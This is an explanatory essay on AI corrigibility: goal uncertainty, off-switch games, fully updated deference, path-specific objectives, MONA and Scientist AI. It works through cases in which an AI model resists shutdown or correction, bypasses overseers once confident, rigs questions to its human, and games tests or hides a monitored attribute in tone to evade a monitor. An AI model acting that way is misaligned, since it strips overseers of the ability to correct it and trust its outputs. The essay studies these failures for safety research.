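The human example is only weak evidence about what engineers can build, since evolution had no reason to keep the two parts separate. A causal goal system keeps them separate by definition, so the arguments about stability apply to it. The critics also argue, without relying on human psychology, that an agent determined to keep its goal can't safely experiment with new versions of itself, because a version that had lost the goal might pretend to have it. Less cautious rivals would improve faster and overtake it. This is plausible if there are rivals and the agent can't inspect its successors, but an agent with a long lead could take the time to be careful.

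People sometimes knowingly change their goals. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake, although she doesn't especially like children now. By the 2001 calculation, she should consider how well the life of a devoted parent would serve the goals she has today, and it would often serve them badly. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which would make her decision consistent with her present goals. It is also possible that she never had a fixed set of goals.

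## Can an agent be uncertain about its final goals and accept correction?

An agent doesn't defend its subgoals, and Yudkowsky points out that it can approve in advance a rule for giving one up. Suppose the commuter expects to hear that the railway is closed only when it is. By her present goals, it is then a good rule to drop her plan to take the train if she hears of a closure, and she has no reason to avoid the news.

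His remedy for final goals that resist change was to treat them in much the same way. The AI regards its stated final goals as hypotheses about what it should be pursuing, and treats the programmers' corrections as evidence about those hypotheses. He called this *external reference semantics*.

### What the goal refers to

Suppose an AI has a stored concept labelled "Friendliness", which contains a description such as "fulfil people's requests and don't override their choices". The AI reports that it is trying to achieve Friendliness. Yudkowsky distinguishes three things this report could mean.

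The AI's goal could be to achieve *whatever the stored concept contains*. An AI that can edit its own memory could then wirehead by replacing the contents with something easier, such as "keep the lights on". It would count a future with the lights on as success because that future would fit the edited concept.

One possible reading is that the description itself is the goal, so the AI is trying to fulfil requests and respect choices. The AI then gains nothing by editing the concept, because it judges the future that would follow the edit by the description it has now. But it judges the programmers' corrections by the same description, so it will resist them too.

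Or it could mean that the AI is trying to achieve *something outside itself that the description approximates*. Changing the description doesn't change this goal, just as changing the colour stored under "sky" to green wouldn't change the sky. If the programmers know something about the real goal, they can tell the AI where its description is wrong, and it has a reason to listen.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with comic scenes. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests, an AI with a fixed description of its goal answers that changing the goal would lead to fewer copies. An AI that treats its goal as a guess stops for a few seconds and asks whether he really meant the whole universe.

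This AI asks its programmers because the delay is a small loss compared with remaking the universe by mistake, so it doesn't need a separate goal of obeying them. If the delay reduces desirability by 1 and the mistake would reduce it by a million, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in a million, assuming the programmers answer correctly.

### What the doubt is worth

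Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The chance that the plan achieves the real goal is then

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

(This counts the plan as a failure whenever the description is wrong, although a plan based on a wrong description could still turn out well by luck.)

This doubt doesn't change most decisions. A rival plan with an 80% chance of fitting the description has a 72% chance of achieving the real goal, so the AI still prefers the first plan. The doubt matters when an option affects what the AI will learn. In Yudkowsky's example, Friendliness might be X or Y. The AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the correct choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing, asking raises the expected value from 50 to 90.

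The AI would lose those 40 points if it cut itself off from its programmers, so it has a reason to keep them informed and able to reply, even if it has no idea what they will say.

As with statements of fact, the AI learns from the programmers' silence as well as from what they say. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts 90% confident that an action is Friendly. An objection lowers its confidence to 0.1%. Silence raises it to about 95%, because the programmers are more likely to comment on unFriendly actions.

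### When the evidence becomes the goal

Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to give an AI external reference semantics. If each goal has a number that programmers raise with one button and lower with another, Yudkowsky warns, the system may be no different from one with several goals of varying strength and a rule for changing the strengths. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he writes. Unless the designers are very careful, the system's real goal will be whatever signals adjust the numbers.

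For example, suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to want gardens or roads. It can build gardens, which are worth 10 if people want gardens, or roads, which are worth 30 if people want roads. The wrong choice is worth nothing. The AI can ask people honestly which they want, or word the question so that everyone answers "roads".

| How the AI treats the answer | Honest question | Rigged question |
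|---|---|---|
| The answer determines the goal | 20 | 30 |
| The answer is evidence about the goal | 20 | 15 |

An AI does better by rigging the question if the answer determines its goal, but if its goal is what people wanted before it asked, it learns nothing from a rigged answer. Building roads after a rigged answer is then worth only 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the AI should ask honestly.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies this kind of incentive in agents that learn their values. He credits Daniel Dewey with having suggested in 2011 that an agent could use machine learning to learn moral facts as well as ordinary ones. Dewey's *value learner* has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and chooses actions by

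EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × [ Σ P(U | *o*) × U(*o*) ]

The outer sum is over possible outcomes *o*, which include everything the agent will have observed by then. The inner sum is over utility functions U, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one given those observations. The formula is compatible with either row of the table, and which row applies depends on P(U | *o*), the rule for drawing conclusions about values from evidence. If the designers write a rule that takes every answer at face value, the AI will rig its questions.

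A system can also learn values without doubting its current ones. Soares describes a learner that rates highly a world full of machines imitating happy people. It predicts that more training examples would lower this rating and lead it to make fewer such machines. If it takes the action with the highest current rating, it may remove its own ability to learn to prevent this. It has a reason to seek the examples only if it expects them to make its ratings *more accurate*.

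### The off-switch game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley expressed a similar idea as a game between a person and a machine, which they called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the agent is uncertain about its reward function and learns about it by interacting with a human expert. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. Researchers now use the broader name *assistance games* for models in which an AI tries to maximise a human's payoff.

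*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach to switching a robot off. The robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for the human. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and that she knows which. The robot's options are then worth

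acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best for the robot because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to wait even if it doesn't value obedience for its own sake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human is rational in this sense. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good. This is another example of the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether to go ahead.

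The result depends on her decision being connected to the value of the action. Suppose the switch instead triggered at random half the time. Waiting would then be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the action were probably good, the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot can therefore reasonably protect itself from lightning, which is as likely to strike during a good action as a bad one, and still leave its owner's off switch alone.

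Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why AI researchers had mostly ignored uncertainty about goals. If an agent can't learn anything more about its reward, it behaves exactly as if the reward were equal to its expected value. Yudkowsky had made the same point when he said that doubt about the goal cancels out of most choices.

### Why deference can run out

Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the child a big red off switch, because it is confident about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing that.

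Suppose the robot has now learned enough to be 95% confident that its action is good. The human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The values become

acting: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

waiting: 0.95 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.05 × (−20) × *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*

The two are equal when *e* is 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If the human makes more mistakes than that, the robot will bypass her. It tolerates fewer mistakes as its confidence grows:

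| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the first row, the robot switches itself off if the error rate is above 43%. In the other rows, it goes ahead without permission.

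The human may be less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by supposing that she allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β at 5, she wrongly stops the good action about 12% of the time but allows the bad one only 1.8% of the time. For the robot that is 95% confident, waiting is then worth about 8.35, still less than the 8.5 it expects from acting without her. So the robot bypasses her even though she would almost certainly stop the bad action, because she would stop the good one too often.

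Designers could make the robot less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot with too much uncertainty will consult the human so often that it is not much use to her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. It also finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

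### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection to this approach is that the AI's uncertainty is temporary. A capable AI can learn what people want by observing them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. He calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from his institute to the Berkeley centre for AI safety led by Stuart Russell.

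The objection applies even before the AI has learned anything, because the AI can foresee that it will learn. Suppose it considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It could score 100 on any one of them by giving up the other two, while people working without it would score 60 on the right one.

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks one goal and pursues it | 33 |
| Compromises, achieving 40 on every goal | 40 |
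| Shuts down and leaves people to pursue the right goal | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, studies people until it is 95% sure, then acts | 95 |

The AI would willingly shut down if it had only the first three options, even though it is much more capable than people. The fourth option gives it a reason to resist.

Designers might try to remove the fourth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from people's behaviour. But trying to shut the AI down is also behaviour, so the AI wouldn't treat that as evidence about the goal either.

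One of Yudkowsky's 2001 examples shows how a small version of this could arise. Programmers tell a traffic-control AI, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. He asks whether the AI would notice anything unusual if they then said 39 for vehicle 4,145. Suppose the AI has learned the general rule and gives only a 0.1% chance to this vehicle being an exception. It expects the programmers to say "39" 99% of the time if the vehicle is an exception, and 1% of the time by mistake if it isn't. Hearing "39" raises the AI's probability of an exception to only 9%, so it has good reason to treat the correction as a slip and keep to 40.

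The AI is probably right about vehicle 4,145. But if the programmers had given it a mistaken rule and tried to correct that rule, the AI would discount their correction for the same reason.

### When the right goal is missing

Resistance is harmful only if the AI has reached the wrong conclusion about what people want. This will happen if the right goal was never among its hypotheses, since no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Astral Codex Ten jokes about an AI that says it will optimise human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Such an AI might accept correction about the colour, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

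*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. In its game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only she knows. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the AI believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

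The faulty AI is still uncertain about her preference and updates on what she says. But it rates the risky action above the safe one under both hypotheses, so nothing she says can change its choice. The sign error and the dangerous preference occur together 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from the expected value of the game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's expected value is negative however she plays.

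Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. The same calculation that favours the risky action tells the faulty AI to ignore the order. Carey compares this with an AI that programmers have *hard-coded* to shut down on command. The human can first order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the AI heads for the risky one. This is worth 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or

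0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

on average. Even this protection fails if the faulty AI can find a route that avoids the point where she can give the order.

Carey adds that a mistaken prior could cause the same problems as the sign error. The earlier theorems assume the AI draws correct conclusions from the evidence, so they don't cover an AI whose starting assumptions are wrong. This is a serious limitation, because people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake they didn't notice. An AI could avoid the problem by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

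### What defenders reply

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI *should* stop deferring once it really knows what people want and is right that a shutdown would leave them worse off. On this view, the objection is about bad priors, and designers should make sure that the right goal has some initial probability, for example by including every utility function that a computer program can express.

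This avoids the zero, but the AI still needs a sound rule for inferring values from behaviour. If it uses the rule that gave Fred the empty box, watching a thousand more people make similar mistakes will only make it more confident of the wrong answer. The defenders are right that every attempt to learn values has this problem, but their critics were hoping that an AI's willingness to accept correction would keep people safe before anyone had solved it.

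Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the problem very compelling, but accepts that uncertainty about the utility function makes a difference only while the AI can still learn something about it. If the AI still had more to learn for many years, assistance games could be a useful stopgap while researchers worked on better methods. A more capable AI would presumably learn faster, which would shorten that period.

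Shutting an AI down may also sacrifice less than the example of the three goals suggests. People could repair the AI and start it again, so they might not have to manage without it. If people could expect to achieve 97 with a repaired AI, the AI should prefer shutdown to the 95 it expects from resisting. But the AI must believe it has a fault that people can repair and that it couldn't correct by studying them. An AI with a mistaken prior may not recognize such a fault.

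### When each side knows different things

An AI that knew a person's values perfectly could still have a reason to defer to that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and that would keep the robot from choosing something disastrous.

Doubt about facts gives an AI a reason to accept correction only if it is trying to serve the human's values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a negative result about *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people modify it or switch it off. It applies to agents that see only part of the world's state and simply maximise expected reward. In the set-up, shutdown gives a reward of 0 forever, and tampering with the reward replaces every later reward with one more than twice the normal maximum.

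Suppose the normal maximum is 1 per step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Doing the intended task is then worth at most 100 in total, while tampering is worth more than 198 from the next step onward. Even great uncertainty about the state of the world doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer shutdown.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, return to an AI that shares the human's payoff, but now each side can see something the other can't. In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

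| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to let the code run only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, and she again lets it run only on version 2.0. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average.

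So under the best policy, the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human for her benefit. But she can't easily tell this AI from one that bypasses her because it has the wrong goal.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best policy is always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, its best policy is to ask about only one type of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the AI ask more selectively, which works best if she can also infer from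 the AI's question which code it has.

Letting the AI send messages doesn't necessarily make it defer more to the human. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. But if it must choose from a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can change the best policy from always asking her to almost never asking.

These results assume that asking the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the original off-switch game also need this assumption. The robot that was 95% confident gained only 1 by waiting for a perfect human, so a delay penalty of 2 would lead it to act without waiting.

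The human in the file example also has to understand why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues consider a person who decides only from her own observations and infers nothing from the AI's choice to ask. More information can then make the outcome worse, even though she and the AI want the same thing. An AI that could choose what to show her might therefore have a reason to show her less.

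## Can designers keep value from flowing along chosen causal paths?

The AI that asked about gardens and roads rigged its question because value flowed back from the higher score to the answer "roads", and from there to the misleading wording. Designers could look for a better goal or try to stop value from flowing back along that one path. To block such paths, they first need to find them, preferably before the system runs.

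### Finding incentives in a graph

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, the utilities it tries to maximise, and chance events and anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

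Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used them to work out what an AI would have reason to observe or control. Two years later, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple test for problems with a single decision. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if the graph contains a path

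decision → … → X → … → utility

An agent can have an incentive to influence X only if a causal path runs from its decision through X to its utility. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the numbers in a particular problem may leave the agent with nothing to gain from influencing X. This is the same rule as passing desirability backward, except that it considers only which variables affect which, not by how much.

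Their main example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

user's original opinions → user's later opinions

The original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to control them. The later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may have a reason to change what the user thinks.

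Suppose the system shows a user 100 posts a day for two days, and can choose either gardening posts or posts meant to provoke outrage. At first she clicks 50% of gardening posts and 30% of outrage posts. A day of outrage posts makes her angry enough to click 90% of them the next day. Two days of gardening posts bring 50 + 50 = 100 clicks, and two days of outrage posts bring 30 + 90 = 120. The system gives up 20 clicks on the first day to gain 40 on the second. Making her angry has become a subgoal, although the system's final goal doesn't include her feelings.

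### Calculating value without the path

The designers could penalise the system for changing her opinions, but they would have to decide which changes are bad. If they penalised every change, the system would have a reason to hide news that might change her mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Its other examples include a market price that the law forbids a trader to manipulate, and the mechanism that gives an AI its reward.

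Their remedy is to calculate value as though the agent's action had no effect on the delicate variable. Let Z(*a*) be the opinions the user would have after action *a*, and let *ā* be some default action. The two kinds of agent maximise

ordinary: E[ U(*a*, Z(*a*)) ]

path-specific: E[ U(*a*, Z(*ā*)) ]

where E is the expected value. The second formula counts the clicks that *a* would bring from a user with the opinions she would have had under the default. If the default is gardening posts, which leave her opinions as they were, the results are:

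| Posts on both days | Clicks the system would really get | Clicks by the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 100 | 100 |
| Outrage | 120 | 60 |

The system now shows her gardening posts. It may still correctly predict that outrage would bring 120 clicks, because the designers changed how it calculates value and left its predictions alone. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that safety shouldn't depend on the AI believing something false. The system also has a reason to keep the new calculation, because it would judge a return to the old one by its present objective. But it is no longer a causal goal system in the full sense, because value doesn't flow along all of its predictive links.

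Everitt and colleagues had already suggested a version of this for the recommender, in which designers train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts. The system would still look for posts she likes, but changing her opinions would not increase its reward. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the model, they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system showed only that post.

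Designers have to estimate Z(*ā*). Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or holding it at its present value. Experiments generally can't measure Z(*ā*) when effects extend over several steps. For example, no real user has seen two days of outrage and kept the opinions of someone who saw none. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions in such cases.

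In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a man is blocking it, standing next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short route. An agent that calculates value as though the man will stay where he is takes the long route.

If this second agent sometimes acts at random, it may push him in by accident. It will then take the short route, because he is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues often want this kind of flexibility, but the example also shows that the method does not make the agent help him. The agent places no value on his position, so it has no reason to pull him out.

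### What happens without any incentive

An agent with no reason to change someone's opinions may still change them as a side effect, because it has no reason to preserve them either. Suppose the user had clicked 55% of outrage posts from the start. Under the path-specific objective, outrage would score 110 and gardening 100, so the system would show her the outrage posts she already liked, and she would still become angry.

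Farquhar and colleagues observed this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Some drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

The method is therefore safe only for a *stable* variable, meaning one where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face attempts at persuasion from all sides, but stability is hard to prove. Designers also have to draw the graph correctly and decide which variables are delicate. If they protect only the user's opinions and she forwards posts to her friends, the system can still gain by making her friends angry.

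### Letting people judge the long term

Designers who can't list every delicate variable could cut all the paths that run through the agent's later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this for reinforcement learning and call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

MONA keeps the immediate gain R(*s*, *a*) from Bellman's equation but replaces the value of later states with *approval*, an overseer's estimate A(*s*, *a*) of how useful the action will be later. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

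R(*s*, *a*) + A(*s*, *a*)

The agent can still learn long plans, but each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it. Later rewards don't count toward a step's score, so training gives the agent no reason to act now to bring them about.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would reject if they understood it. In the first of three test environments, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the program then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. An ordinary agent writes easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, while thorough tests lead to 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. When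 a MONA agent chooses which tests to write, it counts only the 0.9 that either kind would score, so it has no reason to prefer easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in both ways. Ordinary training produced easy tests, high scores and programs that did badly on separate, better tests. MONA produced lower scores and better programs. (The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first, to give training something to improve, so the experiment is somewhat artificial.)

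In their second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped triggering the monitor but learned to convey nationality through tone, so it still scored higher than was possible without that information. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model achieved about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

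The third environment is a grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well, which also made cheating more likely.

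Approval works only if it doesn't depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. The overseer has to judge beforehand whether a step seems good, so the agent still has an incentive to make it seem better than it is.

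MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model can write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. Designers can make the steps smaller, so that an overseer can check each one, but a very capable system might do serious damage in a single small step.

MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. This is a loss in Go, where winning is exactly the right goal, but it is less clearly a loss when the reward is imperfect and nobody can tell a brilliant move from a harmful one. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems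 of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the final goals. The proposed design, *Scientist AI*, has a world model that produces causal explanations of its data and an *inference machine* that uses those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It resembles a causal goal system that has predictive links but no desirability to flow back along them.

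The world model weighs each theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight. One gives a proposed action a 20% chance of killing someone, and the other gives it a 0% chance. The system should report 10%. A system that settled on the second theory would report zero, although the evidence gave it no reason to prefer that theory.

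The system also has to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A system that only predicts what people write can repeat their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI treats the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing, alongside the writer's motives.

Such a system can be used as a *guardrail* for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

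### Do goals come back when people use the predictions?

Bengio and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Someone could write a program that queries the predictor for what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. Together, the program and the predictor would be a causal goal system, with the predictor supplying the world model and the program supplying the final goal.

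Predictions can also influence events when nobody builds such a program. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the predictor forecasts 90%, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and a 5% chance if it forecasts 5%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, and any hidden preference about the bank could determine it instead.

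Bengio and colleagues offer several replies. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This cuts the path from the forecast to the depositors, much as a path-specific objective cuts the path from posts to opinions, and leaves one correct forecast for the bank. (Users then have to allow for the effect of publishing it.)

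They also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer, and ten extra bits would divide its initial probability by 2^10 = 1,024. But they accept that this danger needs more research.

Most of these replies concern goals that might develop inside the predictor. They help less against a person who adds a goal from outside. To guard against that, the proposal relies on a second copy of the predictor to judge whether an answer is too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

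In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported in September 2026 that Canada was contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany 100 million euros.

The main theoretical development came in July 2026, when *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the earlier argument more precise. The paper calls training *consequence-invariant* if it depends only on the fixed data and the initial probabilities, and never on what follows from using the predictor's answers. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind a guardrail.

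The idea is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, each with a 10% chance of arising by accident. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. If one flaw could cause them all, the chance might be close to 10%. Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not favour such a pattern, so it could arise only by accident. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that such accidents are rare.

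The title of LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is bolder than this result supports, although the text mentions the conditions. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by what the predictor could reasonably infer from its data, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts in the training text, but no finished method.

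Useful systems will sometimes have to act, so the 2026 design puts the goal-seeking into separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor checks what that code proposes. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the code proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Independent verification and operational controls provide further protection.

This arrangement should make the goals easier to find than they would be inside a neural network, but people still have to choose them and decide which harms the guardrail checks for. Averaging doesn't help with harms the designers never mentioned, but it helps when their description of a harm is ambiguous, because the guardrail can block an action that is dangerous under only one plausible reading.

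## Do present AI systems have goals of this kind?

A language model has no separate code that states its final goals. Its developers train it to predict text, then train it further by rewarding some answers over others, and any goals it ends up with lie somewhere among billions of numbers. Researchers have to find them by measurement, if there are any to find. (Robot planners with learned world models are a simpler case, because people supply the goal, often as an image.)

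To count as a causal goal system, a trained model would need to have a stable set of final values and to value intermediate states in proportion to how much it expects them to further those final values.

A utility function fitted to a model's behavior is informative only if it also predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that one may be able to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a system that acts purely at random.

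### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter every time. If it always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, which they count as indifference. The fitted utilities predicted other choices much better with this method.

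Their statistical model lets the utility of each outcome vary a little around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a difference into a probability. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.7, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick *x* half the time.

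Fitted utilities predicted the remaining choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. In larger models, a gamble's utility was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which it should equal under expected-utility theory.

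These findings also hold for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven of them, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

No developer would have chosen some of the rankings. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference.

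### Does value follow prediction?

A consistent ranking could still be a long list of unrelated likes and dislikes. To test for instrumental value, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. Suppose that working hard leads to a promotion 70% of the time and taking it easy leads to one 20% of the time. If a model values hard work only for the promotion, its utilities should satisfy

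U(hard work) − U(taking it easy) = (0.70 − 0.20) × [U(promotion) − U(no promotion)]

In Yudkowsky's example, E inherited value from A by this rule. A model that rates a promotion at 10 and no promotion at 0 should rate the starting states at 7 and 2. For each scenario, the researchers found the values of the endings that best fit all four of the model's ratings, then measured the remaining error.

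The error fell substantially as models grew. It was much higher when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the good fit isn't automatic.

This is evidence of instrumental structure, but there is another possible explanation. People write approvingly of both hard work and promotions, and a model could learn both attitudes from them without deriving one from the other. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the firm had abolished promotions. If the model valued hard work as a way to get promoted, it should then value it less. The published test also can't distinguish causes from signs. If a model rated the farmer's low barometer reading highly because low readings usually come before rain, the reading would pass the test even though it doesn't cause rain.

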